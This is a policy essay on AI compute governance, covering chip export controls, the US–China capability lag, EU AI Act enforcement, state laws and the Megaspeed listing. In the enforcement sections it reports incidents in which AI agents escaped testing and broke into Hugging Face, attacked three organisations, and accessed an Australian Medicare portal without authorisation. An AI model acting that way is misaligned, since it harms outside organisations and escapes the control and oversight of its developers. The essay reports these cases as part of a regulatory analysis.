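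If the restrictions hold and the lag still stays near seven months, IFP's calculation either overstates the importance of compute or understates the quality of Chinese laboratories' methods. Researchers also need to track how much compute China has, because an unchanged lag would prove little if smugglers and intermediaries had replaced the lost chips.

Comparing laboratories would help to separate the two causes. Chan told VOA that the crackdown on distillation will mostly affect post-training, and therefore updates to existing models, while the loss of rented compute will affect the large pre-training runs behind new flagship models. If K4 is very late while DeepSeek's V5 arrives on time and performs well, access to rented chips probably explains the difference. Private tests would be the fairest measure of performance.

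Most published estimates of the lead measure how long ago the leader had the follower's current ability. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, contrasts this backward-looking gap with a forward-looking one, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current ability. Someone preparing for a dangerous capability needs the forward-looking number. It could be much longer than seven months if the new restrictions work, but nobody can measure it yet.

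### What can defenders do with the time?

A delay has value if people use it to make the capability less dangerous before it spreads. In 2025 Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, called this period an adaptation buffer. She argued that governments should use it to prepare, because trying to stop the spread of AI indefinitely would fail. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a 2024 paper by Jamie Bernardi and four co-authors, had made a related case and divided the preparations into measures that avoid harmful uses, defend against them or repair the damage.

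In 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of selling the model to everyone. This gave defenders a chance to look for flaws in their software before attackers had a tool of similar ability. 80,000 Hours calls Mythos the first AI model to raise serious national security concerns, and expects China to match it within months.

The July 2026 tests of Kimi K3 suggest that such a buffer exists, because K3 could not build the most severe browser attacks that the best closed models built.

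A restricted release can also lengthen the buffer, because Chinese developers cannot distill a model without querying it. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of new material to learn from. The gap between the two countries' best models might then change very little, even though the public would get the American models later.

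Defenders gain more from the extra time if they can fix security flaws quickly. If organisations fix half of their remaining flaws every two months, an eighth remain after six months and fewer than 2% after a year. If fixing half takes a year, about 70% remain after six months. Large technology companies may resemble the first case, and hospitals with old equipment the second. A few extra months would therefore most help organisations that are already good at security, unless someone pays for the others to catch up.

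Pilz and colleagues warn that time alone may do little against biological threats. The Institute for Progress's *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends both a longer American lead and more government investment in cybersecurity and biosecurity.

### Will the leader spend the time racing?

A company with a lead does not have to use it for safety. If it is seven months ahead, it can pause to test its models or start training a more powerful one. If it starts training, defenders face the next dangerous capability before they have dealt with the last, and the buffers overlap.

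Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September 2026 that democracies should keep their lead as large as possible so that they have "breathing room" to slow down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that any lead would be large enough. She asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the demand for a bigger lead comes more from fear of China than from any measurement, so the promised slowdown may never happen.

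David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, said that every month counted because the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China". Someone who believes that will see each month spent on testing as a loss.

IFP's exchange rate between compute and months of lead suggests that slowing down would shrink the American lead less than Sacks fears. If American laboratories gave up half of their compute, their expected lead would shrink by 3.25 months, and they would still have eight times as much compute as their rivals. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably slow its own companies without an agreement with China and stay ahead, partly because Chinese laboratories would have less to copy.

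Qian's objection would be much weaker if the government said in advance how large a lead it needed and what it would do once it had that lead. Chip controls include no such commitment. They did not require Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview and would not have stopped the company from releasing the model to everyone on the first day.

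## What can law and market access reach that chip controls cannot?

A state can use its laws to make a developer test its models, report accidents and answer questions, none of which chip controls do by themselves. It can do this without making chips or hosting a frontier data centre, as long as the developer has something to lose there, such as customers, staff or property. The European Union has some of the broadest powers of this kind, but it could not use them until August 2026, and so far it has mostly sent questions.

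### Making a rule and enforcing it

Lawyers distinguish the power to make a rule from the power to enforce it. International law lets a state make rules about many things that happen abroad, particularly if they have serious effects at home. But the state's officials cannot search an office or seize a server in another country without that country's consent. Australia could pass a law about AI training in California, but it would change little unless Australia could also penalise developers that ignored it.

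A developer can be connected to a state in several ways, and each gives the state different means of enforcement.

| Connection to the state | What the state can do | How a developer can escape |
|---|---|---|
| It trains models there | Inspect the site, demand records, cut off the power | Train in another country |
| It has its headquarters there | Search offices, question staff, prosecute the company or its managers | Move the company, which is slow and costly |
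| It sells there | Fine the company, seize local assets, order the product off the market | Stop selling there |
| It causes harm there | Investigate, prosecute, ask other governments for help | Keep staff and assets out of the country |

The United States has the first three connections to OpenAI and Anthropic, and China has them to most of its own developers. Nearly every other state has to rely on sales or on harm that has already happened.

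### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act regulates developers mainly through sales. *Article 2* covers anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on these rules, a provider can place a model on the market by offering it as a download, through a cloud service or in an application. Internal use also counts if it is essential to a service that the company sells, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU.

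As a rule of thumb, the Commission considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The provider must document how it built the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

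Models with "systemic risk" carry heavier duties. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will, so the Commission may hear about a model before its training is finished. The provider can argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, but the duties apply until the Commission agrees. They include:

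- testing the model, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
- assessing and reducing systemic risks;
- reporting serious incidents;
- protecting the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse.

Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the ordinary duties, but not if the model has systemic risk.

The threshold can miss a model that is close to the frontier. For example, Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took only a little over half the threshold amount of compute. The European Commission's *Article 51* page reproduces the official text, which lets the Commission designate such a model individually if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The Commission can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts.

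The rules mostly don't apply to companies that adapt someone else's model. In the Commission's interpretation, these companies become providers only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute. For K2.5 that would be about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, far more than adapting a model usually takes.

### What the Commission can do to a provider

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers of increasing severity. The office can demand information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require the provider to take specific measures.

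The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows evaluators to request access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, up to all the access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. A provider in California could supply much of this access remotely, so the Commission would not have to send anyone to the United States, but the provider would have to care about the penalty for refusing.

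The measures can include restricting a model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it, according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page. They ordinarily follow an investigation. In urgent cases, the July regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the rules.

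Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed amount is the maximum for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. He says the maximum is 1% for refusing to provide information or access, but the official text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page sets the same 3% limit for those offences.

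Because the fine depends on worldwide turnover, it can be much larger than the company's profits in Europe. The EU can seize money and property in its member states to collect the fine, but courts elsewhere do not generally collect another government's fines. A provider with European offices and customers therefore has good reason to pay, while one that only publishes files from Beijing may have little.

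### What has the EU enforced so far?

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties. He describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

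A harder test came from incidents earlier that summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations during testing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission contacted both companies in October, partly to find out whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg in December that formal proceedings could start that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

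The companies may have a good legal defence. The privacy association IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, an Italian news report, quotes a Commission official who accepts that the rules do not apply during testing. The official argues that they do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, and gives Hugging Face as an example. Some legal experts disagree, so the courts may have to decide.

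If the companies are right, the Commission could learn about a large training run early but could impose few conditions on the model until its release. This matters because a model in testing may have few safeguards, and its developer may not yet know what it can do.

Experience with another EU law, the Digital Services Act, suggests that any penalties will take time. That law regulates large online platforms, and the Commission has used it against AI too. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission opened an investigation into X in January 2026 after sexually explicit manipulated images appeared on the platform. The images involved X's AI tool, Grok. But the German news site inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* counts only three companies fined since supervision began in 2023, although the Commission had made preliminary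 findings of a breach in 20 cases. The Commission says that its decisions have to stand up in court and that it aims to improve services rather than hand out fines.

The Commission fined X €120 million about two years after opening the case. A frontier model may have several successors in that time. The AI Office also has fewer people. Christoph calls the unit overseeing the most advanced models small, and cites a recommendation to raise the staff supervising general-purpose models to at least 160 by 2030. The emergency power could be much faster, but a small office would first have to notice the danger and understand it well enough to defend its decision.

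### California and New York

California and New York use a higher compute threshold than the EU and combine it with a test of company size. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois lawmakers have taken up the same subject in SB 315.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP |
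| Company size | No minimum | More than $500 million in annual revenue for the heaviest duties | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duties | Test models, reduce risks, secure the weights | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Time to report a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
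| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation |

California relies more on disclosure than on control. A large developer must explain publicly how it assesses catastrophic risks, and the state's attorney general can sue if it does not follow its own framework. No official has to approve a model before release. The fines are also small, since a million dollars is at most 0.2% of the revenue of a company large enough to face the heaviest duties.

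SB 53 covers the internal use of models better than the EU's rules do. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from that use. A developer that kept a powerful model for its own research would still have to send these summaries, whereas the EU would have to show that the internal use counted as placing the model on the market before its rules applied.

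California is also better placed to check what AI companies disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, so California courts can order their employees to testify and hand over documents. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, and these employees may know things that the published reports leave out.

### Why count revenue?

The price of compute helps to explain the revenue test. Training with 10^26 FLOP on H100s at 40% utilisation takes about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs $140 million, and a run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP costs a tenth as much. A well-funded start-up can already afford the smaller run, and more companies will be able to afford the larger one as chips get cheaper. A revenue test lets a state limit the heaviest duties to companies that can pay for lawyers and safety staff.

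But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing would escape California's heaviest duties, whatever it was training. So would a small developer that gave its model away, even if millions of people downloaded it.

### Regulating capabilities or companies

Regulating what a model can do would be more direct than setting a compute threshold, but officials cannot test a model before it is trained. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds that by the time people learn of a capability, someone may have stolen the weights. He also argues that a compute threshold spares most of the industry, because only a few companies can afford frontier training.

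The EU's rule combines the two approaches. Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, and training compute only creates a presumption that it does. The provider can rebut that presumption with evidence, and the Commission can use tests and benchmarks to include a smaller model. This flexibility makes the rule less predictable, since a small developer cannot be sure that the Commission won't include its model.

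Tests also miss abilities that appear after release. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, the first agent based on a language model to find a previously unknown software flaw. The model needed the right tools, in this case a code browser and a debugger, and a developer cannot try every set of tools that its customers might build.

Goemans and colleagues suggest that evaluators ask what someone with given resources and time could get a model to do, rather than look for its absolute limit. They would also regulate the systems people build on models, the behaviour of AI agents, the cloud services that run them and the companies that provide them.

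When regulation applies to the company, its duties to protect weights, monitor agents or listen to whistleblowers can continue from one model to the next, even if a new model takes less compute. Officials can also look at how the company uses models it never sells. But they still need a way to decide which companies to cover, and most of the possible criteria, such as revenue, research spending or the number of chips, have gaps of their own. Goemans and colleagues want rules for companies to complement rules for models, not replace them.

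### An OpenAI agent in an Australian health portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI is not based in Australia. Australia learned of the access months later and then held a hearing.

American chip controls could not have prevented this, because OpenAI is an American company and may buy all the chips it can afford. Australia could not inspect OpenAI's headquarters or order the company to stop a training run. A better test of what law can do without control of hardware is whether Australia could have made a developer in California watch its agents more closely, or at least report the access sooner.

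Australia had a strong claim to make rules because the harm occurred on its own systems, but punishing the company is harder. Computer crime laws usually require that a person intended to gain access and knew it was unauthorised. A company whose agent did something unexpected may have been careless without meeting that standard. Much of the evidence would also be in the United States, so Australian investigators would need help from OpenAI or the American authorities.

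A hearing can embarrass a company and put its answers on the record, but Australia cannot force an executive who stays in California to attend. It has more influence as a market, because OpenAI has Australian customers and wants to keep them. Australia could fine OpenAI's local business, stop government agencies from buying its products or, in an extreme case, ban the products altogether.

These threats work best if a law already sets out what the company must do. In December 2025, the Australian government chose to rely mainly on existing laws instead of passing a general AI act. It could still require any company that sells AI services in Australia to tell an organisation within, say, 72 hours of discovering that an agent has entered that organisation's systems. OpenAI would probably comply, since sending a warning costs far less than losing the market. The rule would have less effect on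 developers with no Australian business, and no effect on intrusions that the developer had not noticed.

Laws elsewhere might not have helped Australia. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers cases such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, so access to a portal might not qualify. If it did, OpenAI would have to inform a Californian agency, which has no duty to tell Australia. The EU was not much better informed about the summer's other incidents. Months later, it was still asking the companies whether European organisations had been affected, although it could fine them for a false answer.

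The case shows that Australia lacked visibility when it mattered. Its leverage came afterwards, and depended on how much OpenAI valued its Australian customers.

### What if the provider leaves the market?

A developer can escape a rule that depends on sales in a country by withholding one product, delaying a release or leaving that market altogether. The state then loses its leverage, and its companies and citizens go without the product.

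In past disputes, technology companies have sometimes complied with governments and sometimes won concessions from them. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it about a month later with new privacy information and controls. In February 2021, Facebook stopped showing news in Australia because of a planned law that would make it pay publishers. It restored the news within about a week, after the government agreed to amend the bill, which then passed.

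The EU is harder to abandon because it has about 450 million people and many large business customers. The European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed its code of practice for general-purpose models. Christoph's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Signing is good evidence that these companies expect to stay, but weaker evidence that they would accept an expensive order. Meta did not sign, but the Act still applies to it, and non-signatories can expect more questions.

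A smaller country can improve its position by copying rules that developers already follow elsewhere. If a company has already tested a model and written the report for the EU, sending the same report to Australia takes little extra work. The country is in a weaker position if it wants something that no larger market requires.

Some danger also remains after a developer withdraws from a country's market. An agent can attack a hospital in a country where its developer has no customers, and a criminal can use a model from anywhere. Market access is therefore better suited to controlling how companies treat their customers than to preventing attacks from abroad.

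### When the model has no provider within reach

Once a developer publishes a model, others can bring it into a market without the developer's involvement, and a recall order does not retrieve the copies people have already downloaded. A fine may also not deter a developer with no offices, sales or property in the EU.

In January 2025, DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek's app disappeared from the Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download its models' weights.

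A developer can also try to exclude the EU in its licence. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models bars European companies from using them directly, although they may use products that contain them. The law firm Freshfields says that, under the Commission's guidelines, a company that puts a model into a product for the EU market becomes the model's provider if the developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU.

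This rule lets the EU regulate the company selling the product, but that company may not be able to do everything required. It can test the model, add safeguards and report incidents, but it may know little about the training data and cannot change how the developer trained the model. If the law makes it responsible for all of this, it may choose another model, which would put some commercial pressure on the developer.

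The state can also act against download sites and cloud companies, but like an American ban on Chinese models, this would hardly affect private copies.

### Can a compute threshold stay useful?

As training becomes more efficient, increasingly capable models fall below a fixed compute threshold, which is a reason to lower it. But training budgets are also growing, so more models exceed it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a proposal to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it regularly, which would limit the duties to a small number of frontier developers.

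The Commission can amend the threshold without a new act of parliament, and the law requires it to consider better algorithms and more efficient hardware. But the threshold doesn't change automatically. The Commission must first decide that it is out of date, and companies will have an interest in that decision. Until then, designating models individually can fill some of the gap, if the AI Office notices them.

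The threshold also depends on honest reporting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical check on the figures developers report. A developer could leave out part of its training or spread the work over several companies.

Cloud companies' billing records offer one way to check, since they already show how many chips a customer used and for how long. In cooperative data centres, software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from power use, network traffic and similar signals. Researchers have not established how well this works when a customer tries to hide the training. Cloud records don't cover developers that own their hardware, though an inspector with access to the site could ask for similar data.

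Belfield would tie these rules to the supply of chips, so that only developers that accepted oversight could accumulate enough advanced chips for frontier training. A developer could then no longer escape the rules just by leaving a market, because it would still need chips for its next model. A government can threaten to withhold chips from companies on its own territory, but it can threaten foreign developers in this way only if it has influence over the chips they buy.

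## Who holds the leverage, and will they use it?

The United States has more influence over the supply of advanced chips than any other country. But it depends on several other governments to produce them, and in less than two years it has tightened, loosened and again tightened its controls. The effect of compute governance therefore depends on how governments use their leverage as well as on how much they have.

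### Who can block what

Each government can interrupt a different step between a chip's design and its use. The times in the table are rough estimates of how soon AI developers would feel the effect.

| Government | What it can block | When developers would feel it | What discourages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Exports of chips and design software, and business with American companies | Months | Lost sales and Chinese retaliation |
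| Netherlands | The most advanced lithography machines, and repairs to them | Years for new machines, months for repairs | ASML's lost sales |
| Japan | Other chipmaking equipment and chemicals | Years for equipment, months for chemicals | Lost sales and Chinese retaliation |
| Taiwan | Manufacture of nearly all the most advanced AI chips | Months | Damage to its largest industry |
| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory | Months | Its companies' factories in China |
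| Hosts such as Malaysia and the UAE | Building permits, electricity and access to sites | Hours or days for electricity | Lost investment |
| China | Purchases by its own companies, and exports of critical minerals | Weeks for purchases, months for minerals | Its need for foreign chips and customers |

Several of these governments could nearly halt production of frontier chips, because nobody could quickly replace what their companies make. But most of their powers are blunt. If Taiwan stopped TSMC from making AI chips, American developers would lose their supply along with Chinese ones. To cut off only one customer, a government has to know where the chips go, and the United States has gone furthest in demanding that information.

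The Netherlands and Japan have mostly used their leverage alongside the United States. The Dutch government has blocked ASML from shipping extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to China since 2019, and both countries restricted more of their chipmaking equipment in 2023. Washington can pressure both countries because many of their machines contain American technology. For example, the light source in ASML's most advanced machines comes from San Diego. The allies' controls still do not fully match the American ones. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) mentions a Senate proposal to compel the allies to restrict exports to Chinese chipmakers as tightly as the United States does.

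Taiwan put Huawei and the Chinese foundry SMIC on its own export control list in June 2025. It relies on American support for its defence, so it is unlikely to refuse a serious American request. South Korea has more to lose from a dispute with Beijing, because Samsung and SK Hynix have large memory factories in China.

China is the main target of the American controls but has leverage of its own. In October 2025 it announced export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and chipmaking equipment. The controls would have covered some foreign products containing tiny amounts of Chinese material, much as the American foreign direct product rule covers chips made abroad with American technology. China agreed to suspend them for a year after Presidents Trump and Xi reached a trade truce. American officials considering a new chip restriction now have to weigh what China might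 withhold in return.

Most countries have none of these powers. A country without chipmakers, large data centres or a big market can rent computing power abroad, download open-weight models and regulate the companies that sell there. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that a group of middle-ranking countries could build their own AI industry, less advanced than the American one but good enough to give them some independence. That would protect them if the United States cut off their supplies, but it would not let them inspect or stop a dangerous training run in Texas or Shanghai.

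### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States came closest to using its leverage worldwide in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule divided countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan, Taiwan and the Netherlands, could import advanced chips freely. Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, could expect to be denied them. All other countries, including India, Switzerland and Yemen, faced limits on imports.

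CSIS calculates that each country in the middle tier could import the equivalent of up to 49,901 H100s through 2027, at a cost of about $1.25 billion. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents needed no licence and did not count towards the limit. A company that met strict security requirements and reduced its dependence on Chinese suppliers could get separate permission to install up to 320,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027.

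According to CSIS, the rule aimed to keep the middle tier at least a generation behind the frontier, which it defined as 10^26 FLOP. The national limit alone would not have guaranteed this. A country that put its whole allocation of 49,901 H100s into one cluster could have performed about 2 × 10^19 operations a second at 40% utilisation, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in about two months. But few governments could have persuaded every company and university to share a single cluster, and the allocation would have stayed fixed while frontier training runs grew about fivefold a year.

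The rule also limited where large cloud companies could put their chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), an American company with a general permit and a million controlled chips would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and at least 750,000 in the United States and allied countries combined. It could have put no more than 70,000 in any one country outside that group.

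Another part of the rule required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries, initially those models trained on 10^26 operations or more. It also covered some weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology. Open-weight models were exempt, as was any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. Each time a developer released a better open-weight model, the controls would therefore have covered fewer closed models. CSIS also warns that the exemption gave middle-tier developers a reason to publish their models, because publication would free the weights from American control.

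On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration told officials not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule had downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status".

More than a year later, US regulations still required a licence to send the most advanced chips anywhere in the world, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). BIS chose to enforce the requirement only for certain countries and for companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Officials could have widened enforcement by changing their guidance, without waiting for Congress or new technology.

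The government formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule only in November 2026, in the same document that restricted remote access. That document also introduced new licence requirements for five countries, all of which had been in the rule's middle tier. The administration thus abandoned the national limits but brought back some of the supervision.

### Selling chips to China

The United States, by contrast, loosened its controls on direct chip sales to China. Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to sell the H200 there under a presumption of denial, meaning it refused them unless there was a strong reason to approve them. It now reviews them case by case.

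Besides protecting supplies for American buyers, the exporter must certify that it will ship no more than half as many of the chips to China as to customers in the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations' scenario of three million H200s for China would therefore require at least six million to have gone to American customers. The exporter must also list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. If companies answer honestly, American officials will learn something about how Chinese companies use the chips, which they do not when the chips are smuggled.

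The policy treats the same Chinese company differently depending on where it wants to put the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept the presumption of denial for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries, possibly because it designed the new conditions, including independent testing in the United States, for direct exports to China. ByteDance might therefore get approval for H200s in Beijing but should expect a refusal if it wants to put them in Johor.

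The United States partly lifted a restriction, but Beijing kept much of its effect by limiting Chinese companies' purchases of the H200. This weakens the claim that the American government alone decides how much compute China has. It also makes the effect of the January policy hard to judge.

### Better terms for the UAE

In July 2026 the United States gave the UAE one of the most favourable export statuses available. UAE government agencies, two Emirati AI companies and eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, can now receive advanced chips there without a licence. Other companies need BIS's approval, through a process that The National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) calls undefined.

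The UAE had more to offer than most countries. The Federal Register notice cites its military cooperation, including its support for an American operation against Iran, and its investments of over $1 trillion in the United States. The UAE also reaffirmed a promise to match its domestic AI investments with investments in American AI infrastructure, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). The notice acknowledges that smugglers might exploit the country's role as a trading hub, but relies on local authorities and an American export control officer to prevent this.

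The approval of the two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42, expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. To keep it, they must become American companies by then or apply again. If they become American, the United States will have used their need for chips to bring them under its jurisdiction.

Malaysia also has sites, electricity and a cooperative government, yet four months later BIS imposed a new licence requirement on it, citing the risk of smuggling. The treatment of the UAE shows that a host country can also improve its position with money and military ties, which have little to do with how safely anyone develops AI.

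### The Megaspeed case

The American government can be slow to use a power it already has, as it was with Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, after noticing suspicious activity while looking for diverted chips. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. The following month Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises. The Justice Department later took charge of the criminal investigation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with export controls.

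The US government did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until 23 November 2026, so for about 17 months Nvidia's own list was stricter than the government's. Nvidia's list applied only to Nvidia and could not stop other chipmakers from selling to Megaspeed.

Before the listing, two cabinet members argued in public about the delay. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Commerce "had the pen". Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and later supported him. Meanwhile, the White House had given the drafting of the remote access rule to others. The document credits the Treasury and the National Security Council, although it is a rule of BIS, which is part of the Commerce Department. A Council on Foreign Relations fellow told Stan that he had never seen a BIS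 rule that BIS had not written.

Several things could explain the delay. Prosecutors sometimes prefer not to alert a suspect, but Megaspeed had known about the investigation since at least the inspections of June 2025. Nvidia might also have used its influence. Democratic lawmakers opened an inquiry into this possibility in November, but the inquiry is not itself evidence that Nvidia did so.

The truce with China is the best-supported explanation for the delay in listing Megaspeed. The Commerce Department had added no one to the Entity List since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), and had also held off listing the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT. Special treatment for Megaspeed would not explain a 13-month pause that covered everyone. But the truce does not explain the whole delay, because the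 investigation began well before the truce did.

Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that one of the six companies listed alongside Megaspeed is a Singaporean unit of Alibaba, which denied ever diverting restricted chips. BIS will review licences to supply the seven companies under a presumption of denial. The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* reports a 30-day grace period for goods already in transit.

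Critics questioned whether the listing would work. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, pointed out that BIS had left out "Footnote 4", which extends a listing to foreign products made with American technology. Most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan, so the omission could matter a great deal. BIS replied that selling Megaspeed any advanced AI chip without a licence was now illegal wherever the chip was made. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* largely supports BIS's position. A separate rule already covers advanced chips made abroad, so any gap probably concerns weaker chips.

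Nvidia is in an awkward position because it is both the main seller of AI chips and an important source of information about their buyers, whom it may know better than officials do. Bessent asked publicly whether the company had known its client and made a serious effort to prevent leaks. On 17 November Nvidia's board announced a committee to oversee export controls and national security policy. The committee may improve the company's checks, but it answers to shareholders who profit from sales.

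The government also has interests on both sides. It was investigating one of Nvidia's customers while the president publicly described Nvidia's leadership as a matter of American economic security. Hours before the listing, and after Trump had intervened on Jensen Huang's behalf, Nvidia's board reinstated Huang as chief executive. He had resigned less than two weeks earlier.

### Is the lever weak, or its holder?

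Supporters of compute governance can blame officials, rather than chip controls, for the delay. When the United States acted in November 2026, Malaysia agreed to cooperate within days, and TSMC and Samsung reportedly began pausing some shipments to Chinese customers. Foreign companies and governments evidently still took American power seriously after 18 months of mixed signals. Officials might have had the same effect if they had acted earlier, so the delay is weak evidence of what chip controls can do.

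Congress could also make the controls depend less on an administration's preferences. Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill that would have required a decision within 30 days on whether to blacklist Megaspeed. Other bills would let Congress review licences to sell advanced chips to China. Lawmakers hoped to attach several export control bills to the annual defence legislation.

Critics can answer that the reasons for holding back are inherent in chip controls. China can restrict minerals whichever party governs the United States, and chip companies will always want to sell to a large market. The concentrated supply chain that lets a government control AI chips through a few companies also makes those companies rich and important enough to influence the government. If nearly any president would hesitate for these reasons, it makes little sense to judge the controls by what a perfectly determined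 president could do.

Past hesitation also weakens later threats. Suppose a foreign data centre earns *G* from a Chinese customer and would lose *L* if the United States cut off its future chips. If it believes there is a probability *p* that American officials will act, and cares only about money, it will drop the customer when:

p × L > G

If *L* is five times *G*, the data centre complies only when it thinks the chance of punishment is above 20%. A long period without new names on the Entity List lowers that estimate, even though the law has not changed. Sudden enforcement can raise it again, but chips delivered in the meantime stay in use for years.

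Each side is right about some of the failures. A dispute between two departments over who should sign a listing is the government's fault, and better administration could fix it. A pause to protect a trade truce also reveals a weakness in compute controls themselves, because a future government would face the same pressure. How much a failure matters also depends on the goal. Denial and delay need steady enforcement, so a lapse does direct damage whatever its cause. The option to restrain AI later can survive a lapse, but it becomes harder to use as more chips accumulate where the government does not monitor them.

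### Controls without consent

People outside the United States cannot vote for the officials who decide how many chips their countries receive. Even Americans have little say beforehand, because export control rules are exempt from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and invite comments. The UAE and H200 rules both took effect under this exemption. The remote access rule invites comments, including from abroad, but only after taking effect.

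American officials justify the controls by pointing to the harm advanced AI could do. In January 2025 they warned that more capable models could help people develop chemical or biological weapons, attack computer networks and carry out mass surveillance. They also argued that China was getting chips through third countries, so controls on China alone would not be enough. Countries that met the security conditions could still get chips and American models.

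The general argument for this position is good. No country has a right to buy another's most advanced technology, and governments have long blocked weapons exports without seeking the consent of potential buyers. If a dangerous model could cause harm worldwide, waiting for every country to agree might leave everyone less safe, including people in the countries that objected. Many national policies also affect foreigners who have no vote. For example, the EU's AI Act changes how American developers test their models.

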